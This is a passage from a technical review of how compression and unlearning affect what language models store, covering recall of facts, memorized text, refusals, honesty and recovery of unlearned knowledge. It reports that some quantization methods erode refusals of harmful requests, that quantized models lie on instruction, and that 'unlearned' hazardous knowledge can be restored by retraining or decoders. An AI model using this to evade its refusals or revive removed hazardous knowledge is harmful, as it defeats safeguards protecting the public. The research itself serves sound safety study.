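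These models kept all their original weights, so the facts were still stored. Rounding the activations only stopped the models from expressing them. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they also quantized the weights to 4 bits.

Ning and colleagues also found that rare facts are more easily lost, in six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared scores on C-Eval, which covers academic subjects, with scores on RoleEval, which asks about particular people and fictional characters. Most models kept a larger share of their C-Eval score, and the difference was modest after quantization and wider after pruning. This evidence is weaker because the two tests differ in much more than how rare their facts are.

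By contrast, Wu and colleagues found that compressed models usually kept a larger share of their accuracy on questions about obscure subjects than on questions about popular ones. They compressed three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with 11 methods and sorted the PopQA questions into thirds by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The share was larger for the most obscure third than for the most popular third in 104 of 105 combinations of model and setting. On a second set of questions, Head-to-Tail, this happened in 82 of 105.

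Differences in compression method explain only part of the conflict. At 4 bits, three of the four quantization methods affected the thirds similarly, with each third keeping a share of its accuracy within 5.3 percentage points of the overall share. Pruning produced much larger differences. But Wu's and Ning's groups both pruned Llama-3.1-8B with SparseGPT and drew opposite conclusions about the long tail.

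All three studies report losses as shares of what the model could do before compression, so the choice between relative and absolute measures does not explain their different results either. In Wu and colleagues' tests, accuracy started higher on popular subjects, so losing a larger share of it also meant losing more percentage points.

Correct guesses are a likelier explanation. Some PopQA questions, such as those about a person's occupation, have a few common answers that a model can guess. The scoring also accepts any response that contains a correct answer. Suppose that a model answers 46 percent of the questions about popular subjects and 16 percent of those about obscure ones correctly, and that 10 percentage points of each come from guessing. If compression erases half the stored facts in both groups but leaves the correct guesses intact, accuracy falls to 28 and 13 percent. The model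 then keeps 61 percent of its accuracy on popular subjects and 81 percent on obscure ones, although it lost the same share of stored facts in each group.

One result fits this explanation. When Wu and colleagues removed 5 percent of Llama's layers, the model lost 38 to 40 percent of its correct answers in both the popular and the middle third, but only 19 percent in the obscure third. If popularity itself made facts fragile, the middle third's loss should have been between the other two. Sathyanarayanan and Xu's measure of rarity would also put easily guessed answers among those that every model knows, which they found the most durable.

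On balance, the evidence therefore suggests that compressed models lose rare, arbitrary facts first, but the role of guessing is an inference. A direct test would sort the same questions by both page views and the number of models that know the answer, and exclude questions that a model could guess.

### Word-for-word text

Sasi (2026), in *Bits and Memories*, measured how much memorized text survives quantization in three Pythia models. Researchers have published lists of 64-token passages that each of these models can recite from its training data. Sasi gave each model the first 32 tokens of each passage on its list and counted the passage as extractable only if the model produced the next 32 exactly. He also tracked general ability using perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits per token. The table shows how much of each remained at 4 bits, with ability measured as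 the original model's perplexity divided by the quantized model's.

| Parameters | Passages still extractable | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 39% | 71% |
| 410 million | 27% | 58% |
| 1 billion | 72% | 96% |

At 8 bits, the models could still recite at least 97 percent of the passages. At 4 bits, recitation fell faster than general ability at every model size. Sasi concludes that quantization does not protect private training data, and that larger models probably leak more after quantization. The first conclusion is well supported for these models, but the second rests on only three models, and the middle-sized one retained the least.

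Recitation may fall faster partly because its test is strict. A single wrong token makes a passage count as lost, so an error rate of 1 percent per token would lose about 28 percent of 32-token passages, which is the loss in the largest model. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so these errors would barely change it. Memorized text may therefore be less fragile, compared with other knowledge, than these figures suggest.

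Pruning attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, can suppress recitation even more. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) searched for heads they could remove without making a model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. When they removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL, the number of passages the model could recite from a 32-token prompt fell from 5,540 to 473. Its perplexity on other Wikipedia text improved from 10.1 to 9.2. Across three models and two ways of choosing heads, recitation fell by 44 to 94 percent.

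Much of this reduction does not depend on which heads are removed. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, removing the chosen heads left 2,875 of 20,000 passages, and removing the same number at random left 4,326. Choosing the heads carefully mainly protected prediction, since random removal raised perplexity from 7.6 to 18.3. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro selected heads and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, so the pruned models may have lost abilities that such text does not test. They also warn that longer prompts or other ways of generating text might still recover the passages.

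### Removing weights by loss curvature

Most pruning methods do not target any particular kind of content, but the edit by Merullo and colleagues targets memorized text. It relies on the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. A memorized passage has high curvature in the directions it depends on, because a small change there keeps the model from reciting it correctly. Different passages depend on different directions, so averaging over many texts makes each of these directions look nearly flat, while directions that many texts use keep a high average.

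The researchers applied this to OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They ran about 20 million tokens through it and recorded two things for each weight matrix: its inputs, and the gradients, which measure how the loss responds to changes in its outputs. They then found the main independent patterns in each. Pairing an input pattern with a gradient pattern gives one direction in the weights, and the average curvature along it is approximately

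gᵢ × aⱼ,

where gᵢ is the mean squared strength of the gradient pattern and aⱼ that of the input pattern. In the feed-forward parts of three late layers, they kept the directions with the highest values until these made up 60 percent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

After the edit, the share of a set of memorized training passages that the model could recite fell from 99.9 percent to 3.4 percent, and perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The table shows how much of its original score the model kept on each kind of task.

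| Task | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The damage was quite specific to arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a harder test, its mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, while its computer science score stayed at about 26 percent.

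Accuracy also fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78 percent for the chief executives of companies but barely changed for common relations, such as a country's largest city. The ranking by frequency is approximate, because it comes from an earlier model trained on different data. Still, this method should produce such a pattern, because it removes the directions that help least on average, and a direction that matters greatly to only one text in a million helps little on average. The method is therefore closer to the threshold rule than ordinary quantization is, which rounds every weight.

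von Rad and colleagues seem to find the reverse order, with knowledge surviving better than reasoning. After they pruned half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with a method called Wanda, the model kept 84 percent of its knowledge score and 40 percent of its reasoning score. But two of their three reasoning tests consist of mathematics problems, which Merullo and colleagues also found fragile. The knowledge tests were multiple choice, where a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. On MMLU, which has four options per question, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 40.6 percent. Subtracting the 25 percent that guessing would give leaves 36.4 points before pruning and 15.6 after, so the model kept only 43 percent of its advantage over guessing.

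Multiple-choice tests also hide a loss of recall. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that heavily pruned models could often still pick the right answer from a list when they could no longer produce it. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, LLM-KICK, in which models lost over 97 percent of their accuracy on factual questions after one kind of pruning, while perplexity stayed reasonable. Quantization usually does less damage. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reduces factual recall modestly, harms smaller models more, and occasionally improves recall.

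### Refusals

A compressed model can refuse fewer harmful requests even when its writing stays about as good as before. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six small models. In nine of them, quantization left text quality within 2 points of the original or improved it, while the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest fall was in a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. The quality scores compare a response's wording and meaning with a reference text, so they cannot show whether the model lost its refusals before its facts.

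The damage depended more on the method than on the number of bits. With a 4-bit format called Q4_K_M, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points. With two other 4-bit methods, the rate changed by up to 57 points (AWQ) and 51 points (GPTQ). Q4_K_M takes slightly more space in practice, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

Other work also finds no consistent order. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites evidence that quantization can strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to refuse. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) quantized only the cache, a temporary store of intermediate results that a model keeps while processing text. With a 3-bit cache, Llama-3.1 lost only 1.7 percent of its refusals, although its perplexity rose to 31. Mistral lost many of its refusals while its perplexity rose little. Gemma 2 kept its refusals at 3 bits but lost 92 percent of them at 2 bits.

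Pruning studies disagree about which weights refusals depend on. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) found that refusals eroded by 9 percent when it removed the smallest 10 percent of the weights from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and by 14 percent when it removed 20 percent. The paper suggests that safety training relies on small weights, which this kind of pruning removes first. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that removing 30 components that had seemed critical for refusals from a model that processes both images and text left a refusal rate of 32.5 percent, while removing 30 random ones left 32.6 percent. In that model, refusals seem to depend on many components at once.

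### Honesty and social bias

The third way to shrink a model is distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate the original. The distilled models that von Rad and colleagues tested began as cut-down versions of the original, so the new training could partly redistribute what they held. The table gives each compressed model's score as a percentage of the original's, so a figure above 100 means the score improved.

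| Model and method | Knowledge | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Safety | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, half pruned (Wanda) | 84 | 40 | 89 | 101 | 85 |
| Llama, 4-bit (AWQ) | 100 | 87 | 91 | 98 | 68 |
| Llama, 4-bit (GPTQ) | 100 | 81 | 93 | 84 | 77 |
| Llama, distilled (Minitron-Width) | 95 | 61 | 54 | 84 | 75 |
| Qwen, half pruned (Wanda) | 90 | 79 | 94 | 77 | 58 |
| Qwen, distilled (Low-Rank Clone) | 92 | 57 | 96 | 72 | 124 |

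Safety here means resisting attempts to bypass refusals, refusing harmful requests, and avoiding needless refusals. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, safety had almost no correlation with retained performance (−0.04). Some of the high safety scores may mean little, because a badly damaged model can seem safe when it simply can't help. A version of Wanda that removes exactly two of every four consecutive weights left Llama with 27.6 percent on MMLU, close to guessing, but with 96 percent of its original safety score.

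Truthfulness tracked performance closely, probably because many tests of it also require knowledge. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge simple statements true or false. Llama-3.1-8B was right 97 percent of the time at 16 bits, 95 to 97 percent at 4 bits, and 68 to 85 percent at 2 bits. Quantized models often gave false answers when a prompt told them to lie, although their internal states still distinguished true statements from false ones. This is weak evidence that quantization makes models less honest, because lying when told to is also following an instruction.

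A more practical concern is that users would get little warning when a compressed model can no longer recall a fact. In Wu and colleagues' tests, even mild compression made 22 to 35 percent of previously correct PopQA answers wrong, and the models' median confidence in these new errors was still about 0.4 to 0.6.

Compression can shift social bias in either direction, so it makes little sense to ask whether a model loses it early or late. Wu and colleagues measured how often a model prefers the stereotyped reading of a sentence about someone's occupation. After 3-bit quantization, Llama's preference for stereotypes rose by about 6 points in sentences with male pronouns and fell by about 4 in those with female pronouns, while the overall score barely changed.

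### Does fragile mean small?

Whether a behaviour survives compression, or how early it disappears, does not establish how much capacity it uses. Its resistance to damage depends on how many copies or alternative routes the model has for it, and on how large an error it takes to change the output. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score exceeds 5, and a certain request scores 5.2. An error that lowers the score by 5 percent brings it to about 4.9, and the model complies. The result is the same whether the machinery that computes the score takes up a thousand bits or a billion.

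Refusals in quantized models may fail in much this way. Kadadekar measured the direction in each model's activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Its cosine similarity to the original direction stayed above 0.97 in every quantized model tested, even where refusals had collapsed. The models therefore probably still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but no longer reliably refused the harmful ones. The cache experiments also suggest this, because models in those experiments refused less even though their weights were unchanged.

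If a behaviour survives compression, it needs no more bits than the compressed model contains. For a model with 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, that upper limit is 32 billion bits, which also have to hold everything else the model can do. This limit is too loose to show whether refusals or honesty take up enough room to displace any facts.

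## Does unlearning remove stored knowledge or hide it?

Most unlearning methods hide much of the knowledge they target but leave it in the model's weights. The best evidence comes from relearning tests, in which researchers retrain an unlearned model on some of the targeted facts and find that it can again recall other, unrelated ones. However, two common methods seem to have erased facts that a model had learned in a short extra round of training, and small artificial networks can lose a feature almost completely. The evidence of removal is much weaker for knowledge from pretraining, which matters most for safety.

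### The unlearning objective

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, which researchers call the forget set. The ideal result is the model that developers would get by retraining from scratch without that data. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so most methods start from the finished weights, θ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the usual objective, which is to minimize

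L_forget(θ) + λ × L_retain(θ).

The first term is low when the model does badly on the forget set. The second is low when the model does well on a retain set, a sample of the material developers want to keep. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. In the simplest methods, gradient ascent and gradient difference, the first term is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, so training raises the loss on the forget set. Gradient ascent omits the second term. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as answers to avoid. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disturbs the model's internal activity on hazardous text and keeps it steady on other text.

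Matching a model retrained without the forget set is harder than meeting this objective, which only scores the model on two samples of text. A model can meet the objective whether or not the facts are still stored. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) points out that if the forget set contributed to some wider ability, a retrained model would lack that ability, so a properly unlearned model must too. By this definition, a method that keeps the ability may be useful, but it counts as suppression or editing rather than unlearning.

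### Why hiding is cheaper than erasing

Hiding knowledge should take fewer bits than erasing it. Suppose a developer wants to remove 10,000 of the invented biographies described earlier. At 47.6 bits each, they contain 476,000 bits, and erasing them means changing the weights that hold that information. If the retain set contains no biographies, the model can instead learn to respond differently to any biographical question. It can already recognize such questions, so one small change hides all 10,000 biographies.

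Hiding 10,000 biographies takes more capacity if the developer wants to keep another 990,000, because the model must then distinguish the people to hide from the rest. Picking out 10,000 people from a million takes about 81,000 bits, or 8 bits per hidden person, which is still only a sixth of the information in their biographies. Removing and hiding both lower the forget term, and the objective has no term that rewards freeing capacity.

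This argument concerns the shortest possible change, which training does not always find. Random noise could also destroy the facts without anyone having to specify them, but it would damage everything else that uses the same weights. If the argument holds in practice, unlearning should change the weights little, its effect should often depend on surface features of the input, and undoing part of the change should bring back many facts at once.

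Unlearning changes the weights only slightly. Zhang and colleagues note that common unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of at most 0.00001, while Meta pretrained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at a peak of 0.0003. Quantization can undo such small changes. Across several methods, Zhang and colleagues found that unlearned models retained 21 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after rounding to 4 bits.

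According to *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), the steps between 4-bit values are about 16 times as wide as those between 8-bit values, so 4-bit rounding often returns a weight to its old value if unlearning changed it only slightly. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) presents a method whose effect largely survives 4-bit rounding. But on one measure of how much of the forget set a model reproduces, the quantized model scored 5.8, compared with 20.1 for a quantized model retrained without that data. Because the score is so far below that of a model that never saw the data, this method may also be suppressing knowledge rather than removing it.

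There is also evidence that some unlearning methods make models react to surface features. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) replaced some of the wrong options in ordinary multiple-choice questions, on subjects such as abstract algebra, with terms common in the forget set. The right answers stayed the same, but some unlearned models now answered wrongly or at random. Models also gave less of the information they were supposed to keep when the same prompt also asked about forgotten material.

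### Relearning tests with independent facts

The third prediction is about recovery, which Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested directly. They define removal in terms of mutual information. Let Y be the answer to a question and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0.

Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the real world, where the answer is 1948, and one where it is 1949. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

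Researchers cannot calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it through further training. They collect facts that reveal almost nothing about each other, such as the years of unrelated events. After applying unlearning to all of these facts, they train the model on some of them and test it on the rest. If accuracy on the untrained facts returns, the information must have still been in the weights, and the further training only made the model more likely or better able to express it.

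Earlier relearning tests often trained a model on the same material used to test it. A model that recovered a fact might have stored it all along or learned it again during the test. Counting the training steps needed for recovery does not fully solve this, because nobody knows how many steps a model would need if the fact were gone.

Deeb and Roger tested unlearning by gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Three of their datasets tested knowledge from pretraining, covering the years of twentieth-century events, general academic questions and hazardous subjects. They divided each unlearned model's accuracy on the facts left out of retraining by the original model's accuracy on those facts after the same retraining. The ratio was at least 88 percent for every method that had largely preserved the model's other abilities. In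 one experiment, they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on material the model was meant to keep fell to 25 percent, but accuracy on the years it was meant to forget was still high after retraining.

The 88 percent is somewhat too high as an estimate of stored knowledge because it includes lucky guesses. Guessing among four options gives a score of 25 percent on average. If the original model scored 65 percent, a ratio of 88 percent would mean the unlearned model scored about 57 percent. It would then have regained about 80 percent of the original's advantage over guessing, which would still be most of the knowledge.

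The results differed for made-up birth years that Deeb and Roger had taught the model in an extra round of training. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but the ratio was below 35 percent for the other two methods. A model that had never seen these birth years scored up to 31 percent after the same further training, so the two methods had probably removed most of the information, or hidden it in a way the test could not undo. Deeb and Roger suspect that short extra training changes a model only superficially and is easier to reverse. Many unlearning benchmarks use knowledge added in this way, so they may overstate how well methods would remove hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining.

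Recovering a fact after unlearning is strong evidence that it was still stored, but failing to recover it is only weak evidence that it is gone. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, training on some facts would not expose the others. To check how serious this problem is, Deeb and Roger deliberately built a model with hidden facts. They taught it random birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays using only the second half. The unlearning had to preserve other birthdays of the same kind, so it could not hide them all. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35 percent after unlearning and quickly rose to 83 percent with further training. The test can therefore detect fairly selective hiding, at least when the hiding is artificial.

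### Later relearning tests

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, found similar recovery with facts about celebrities. They unlearned these facts from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model until it answered none of the test questions correctly, then trained it on a tenth of the forget set and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose to 68 percent for gradient ascent, 53 percent for RMU, 48 percent for gradient difference and 18 percent for NPO. The model had scored 92 percent before unlearning.

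Yang and colleagues treat 33 percent as the score for guessing, so the first three figures are clear signs of stored knowledge. The 18 percent for NPO is not, but it does not establish removal either. A score of zero after unlearning is also suspicious. The model either chose none of the options or avoided the right one, which it could not do reliably without some information about the answer.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tests 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on hazardous questions about biology and computer security. After a modest amount of further training, accuracy rose by 27 percentage points for the unlearning method RMU and 30 points for a variant of it. Low recovery is evidence of removal only if the model still works and had stopped answering the hazardous questions before the further training. Versions that unlearning had barely changed had little to regain,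 and others can seem to resist relearning because unlearning has damaged the whole model. To detect such damage, the study also measures how much the model's internal structure has changed for general material.

Few such tests use independent facts, although *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reuses Deeb and Roger's design to compare newer methods. Without them, recovery can be misleading. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trained unlearned models on a small part of a forget set of news articles, then measured how well they recited the forget set. For the model unlearned with gradient difference, the recitation score rose from 22.5 to 73.2, well above the original model's 56.3 before unlearning. The further training must have taught the model some of the text, so the rise overstates how much had survived.

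Relearning speed has a related weakness. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure it in image models by adding up the model's excess error on the forget set throughout relearning. Slow relearning gives a high score, which they take as a sign that little of the data's influence remains. But they also prove an upper limit on the score that rises as the weights become harder to optimize, so a method could raise the score by making training harder while leaving the information in place.

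### Which training brings facts back

Unlearned facts can return even when later training is unrelated to the forgotten topic. This matters because developers and users often train models further for harmless reasons. Hu and colleagues trained models further on text at three levels of relevance to the forgotten topic. For a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, they used text about Harry, text about wizards and magic in general, and meaningless filler. They found that more relevant text restored more of the unlearned knowledge.

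*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this effect came from how it was measured. Each model trained on its dataset once, so models with larger datasets received more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when it was measured. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of updates and recorded the highest recovery at any point, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. In the Harry Potter case, the filler text did about as well as the others.

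The researchers then compared further training data that shared a topic with the test questions and data that shared their syntax, meaning similar wording and sentence structure. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors and then unlearned those about 10 of them. In the test, the model had to give the 10 authors' full names from details such as a birthplace and birth date. The first set of further training data contained other questions about the same 10 authors, and the second contained questions about the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test. The second set had an average similarity to the test questions of 0.45, compared with 0.23 for the first, on a scale where identical sentences score 1.

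Questions with similar wording consistently restored more names. At one stage of unlearning by gradient ascent, similarly worded questions about other authors restored names after only a few updates, while questions about the forgotten authors restored nothing even after many.

This is also good evidence that the model still stored the names. One invented author's full name reveals almost nothing about another's, so training on the similarly worded questions could not have taught the model the missing names. Training on questions about the forgotten authors worked less well, even though those questions contained the names. Unlearning therefore seems to have weakened the model's response to a particular form of question, much as we would expect from the capacity argument.

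Yoon and colleagues reduced recovery by rewording the forget set in many different ways before unlearning. Unlearning was also faster and preserved more of the models' other abilities. The more varied wording may have removed the names more completely or hidden them from more kinds of question, and lower recovery alone doesn't show which.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers have also looked for the missing knowledge inside unlearned models. Yang and colleagues estimated how each neuron affects the probability of a forgotten answer by multiplying the neuron's activity by the gradient of that probability. Neurons with a positive result support the answer, and those with a negative result suppress it.

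Most unlearning methods mainly increased the influence of neurons that suppress the answer. The neurons that support the answer kept much of their influence, which they should have lost if the fact had been removed. Yang and colleagues call the suppressors spurious unlearning neurons. Their method penalizes any growth in suppression, so that training has to weaken the supporting neurons. After retraining on a tenth of the forget set, models unlearned with this method reached only 15 percent accuracy, compared with 48 percent for the gradient difference method it builds on.

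In a very small network, researchers can read stored knowledge directly from the weights. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to detect whether an input satisfies any of several logical clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". Each neuron's weights show which clauses it detects. Gradient ascent could stop a network from recognizing a clause while barely changing the direction of the relevant weights. The cosine distance was at most 0.002, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated.

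Further training on the other clauses brought back the erased one in 46 percent of these networks, even though the other clauses shared no variables with it. The figure was 83 percent for a second method, which subtracts the weight changes that training on a clause produces. Kodama and colleagues found that the weights moved back along almost exactly the same line they had followed during unlearning. When they instead trained a new network to imitate the old one on the remaining clauses (a form of distillation), the old encoding disappeared and training on the other clauses never restored the erased one. These networks are far simpler than language models, but they show that a network can lose a behaviour completely while keeping nearly all of the structure behind it.

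Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measure what remains in bits. Let Y be whether a text belongs to the forget set, B the original model's internal state when it reads the text, and U the unlearned model's. They divide the information in the original state into two parts:

I(Y, B) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge.

Unlearned knowledge is information about Y that only the original model's states contain. Residual knowledge is information about Y that both models' states contain. Y has only two values, so neither can exceed 1 bit per text. Goel and colleagues estimate residual knowledge by training a simple classifier on each model's states and requiring the two classifiers to predict Y and agree with each other. The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about invented authors.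 SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO.

| Method | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained without the data | – | 0.002 | – |

Every unlearning method left far more residual knowledge than retraining did. Models with more residual knowledge were more vulnerable to attempts to recover the forgotten material. The figures are rough, however. All the methods start from the same model, so removed and residual knowledge should add up to the same total for each, but the sums range from 0.63 to 0.89.

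The measure also concerns only whether a text belonged to the forget set. A model might still recognize an author's name after losing the author's birthday, or it might have kept the birthday in a form that these classifiers can't detect. Still, a model that hides facts selectively has to distinguish the questions it blocks from others, so hiding would leave this kind of trace.

Reisizadeh and colleagues look for the answers themselves. They first prove that a model can keep an answer in its internal state and reveal nothing about it in its output. The final layer turns the state into a score for each possible token, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose that the answer affects the state only along a direction that raises all scores almost equally, with differences of at most ε. The information that reaches the output is then at most proportional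 to ε². The information in the state is at least

½ log₂(1 + s/τ²) bits,

where s measures how widely the possible answers are spread along that direction and τ² is the variance of the noise. If s is 15 times τ², the state contains at least 2 bits about the answer, even if ε is zero and the output reveals nothing. The theorem establishes that this can happen, but experiments have to determine whether it does.

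The researchers therefore trained a small decoder on the states of each layer to produce the forgotten answers. They used 80 percent of the questions for training and the other 20 percent for testing. On three benchmarks, the decoders recovered substantial information that the models no longer output. For example, when asked for the year of a party that a television presenter hosted, the model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a decoder on one of its late layers produced the correct answer, 2005.

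Some of this recovery may come from what the decoders learned in training, since one benchmark has 20 questions on each author and a decoder may have seen other questions about the same person. Still, the results for RMU suggest that weaker tests can miss knowledge. Simple classifiers had found little hazardous knowledge in a model's internal states after RMU, and RMU left the least residual knowledge in Goel and colleagues' study. But the decoders, which generate free text, recovered much more. RMU also did badly in most of the relearning tests. Scrambling a model's internal states can make information hard to read without removing it from the weights.

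Reisizadeh and colleagues also trained models to resist such decoders. On news articles, the recitation score after relearning was 26.8 with their method and at least 39.5 with the other methods. On facts about invented authors, their method scored the same as NPO after relearning. Making knowledge harder to decode may remove some of it, but the evidence is mixed.

### Why facts are hard to remove separately

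Superposition would cause problems even for a method that tried to erase facts, because changing one feature disturbs others that overlap with it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, study this for entities such as people and brands. They call two entities superposed if the directions that represent them have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in at least one layer, after correcting for what all entities have in common. In experiments on three areas of knowledge and two model families, removing some entities damaged the models' knowledge of others that overlapped with them. The affected entities need not be related in meaning to the removed ones, and a developer who checks only the entities in the removal request will not notice the damage.

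A small network makes the trade-off exact. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained networks to compress 16 features into 4 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Suppose that features A and B have directions with cosine similarity ρ. Any linear edit that removes B completely and leaves A intact must amplify some other input by a factor of at least

1 / √(1 − ρ²).

This is 2.3 when ρ is 0.9 and 7.1 when ρ is 0.99. If A and B lie on the same line, no such edit exists. Removing B's direction from networks where A and B pointed in opposite directions raised the average error on A from 0.020 to 0.046.

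Training the network to stop reporting B did not change the error on A, because B's signal was still there and the output layer only stopped passing it on. Restoring one number in the output layer, a bias, let the network detect B again, though less well than before. The chance that it ranked an input with B above one without B rose from 0.505, about chance level, to 0.815. Overlap therefore also favors hiding a feature over erasing it, because erasing it would raise the retain loss.

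Samanta and colleagues also found conditions in which the network lost most of B. Their first experiments froze the layer that compresses the features. When they let that layer change as fast as the output layer, the strength of B's representation fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer helped. Training the other 15 outputs could weaken B even without a penalty on B's own output, because B interfered with them. More flexible classifiers could still detect traces of B.

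The unlearning objective doesn't directly reward freeing capacity, but the retain term can reward it indirectly when the unwanted knowledge interferes with what the model must keep. Freeing capacity this way in a language model would probably take long training on a wide range of retained text, whereas most unlearning runs are short and change the weights little.

There is not yet good evidence that unlearning frees a useful amount of capacity in a language model. *Digital Metabolism* (2026) reports signs of better mathematical reasoning in a 500-million-parameter model after it unlearned 15 geographic facts. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold a billion bits, while 15 facts at 50 bits each would use only 750. Freed capacity can therefore hardly explain the change, and *Digital Metabolism* mentions that the training may simply have made the model's answers longer.

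### Deleting with only the model and the forget set

Some unlearning methods use only the trained model and the forget set. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that in some cases no such method can match retraining, because ordinary training may have discarded information that the retrained model would need.

Their simplest example is a program that learns a cutoff on a line of numbers. Every number above the cutoff is positive, and the program stores only the smallest positive example it has seen. Suppose one dataset has positive examples at 10, 11 and 50, and another has them at 10, 40 and 50. Both produce the same model, which stores 10. Retraining without the example at 10 would give 11 for the first dataset and 40 for the second. An unlearning method given only the stored 10 and a request to delete it cannot determine which is right.

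Radić and colleagues calculate how much a model would have to store to avoid this problem. With n examples drawn from N possible positions, the ordinary program retains about log₂(N/n) bits about its data. To handle any request to delete up to m examples, where m is at most half of n, it must retain at least on the order of

m × log₂(N/n) bits.

If N is 1,000 times n, the ordinary program stores about 10 bits, while preparing to delete 100 examples takes on the order of 1,000 bits. For some learning methods, including a standard linear classifier, the gap between the models that retraining could produce has no upper limit.

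These proofs cover simple learning methods, and no comparable result exists for language models. A model that stored its whole dataset would also avoid the problem, but language models have far less room than that, about one bit per 520 training tokens in the example given earlier. The threshold rule suggests that if developers removed many common facts from the training data and retrained, the new model would use the freed room for facts and patterns that had fallen just below the threshold. The original model never stored these, so no method could recover them from its weights and the forget set.

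This limit applies to matching a retrained model, which is harder than making one fact unrecoverable. A method could destroy a fact by overwriting it, without any information about what a retrained model would have stored instead. Developers who still have the rest of the training data can also avoid the limit, because further training on that data can supply what the original model discarded.

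## Can knowledge be kept out, or stored where it can be removed?

Developers can keep much unwanted knowledge out of a model's weights, but usually only by acting during training or by training a new model. They can filter the training text, train a new model to imitate an unlearned one, or confine the knowledge to parts they can later delete. Unlearning after training often leaves facts in the weights, so these alternatives need to meet a stricter standard, that the final model doesn't contain the facts at all. The evidence of meeting that standard is strongest for filtering, although a filtered model can still use hazardous facts supplied in its prompt.

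### Filtering the training data

A filter discards training documents about an unwanted subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built one to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. A language model compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on such subjects. If a training document contained at least two of these terms, a small classifier judged whether to discard it. More than 90 percent of documents skipped this step, so the classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing that training took. The strictest version had no classifier and discarded every document with at least two listed terms, which was 8 to 9 percent of the total.

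The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Filtering did not reduce the models' general abilities. The models trained on filtered data scored at chance on questions about the filtered subjects when the test compared the probability they assigned to each answer without showing them the options.

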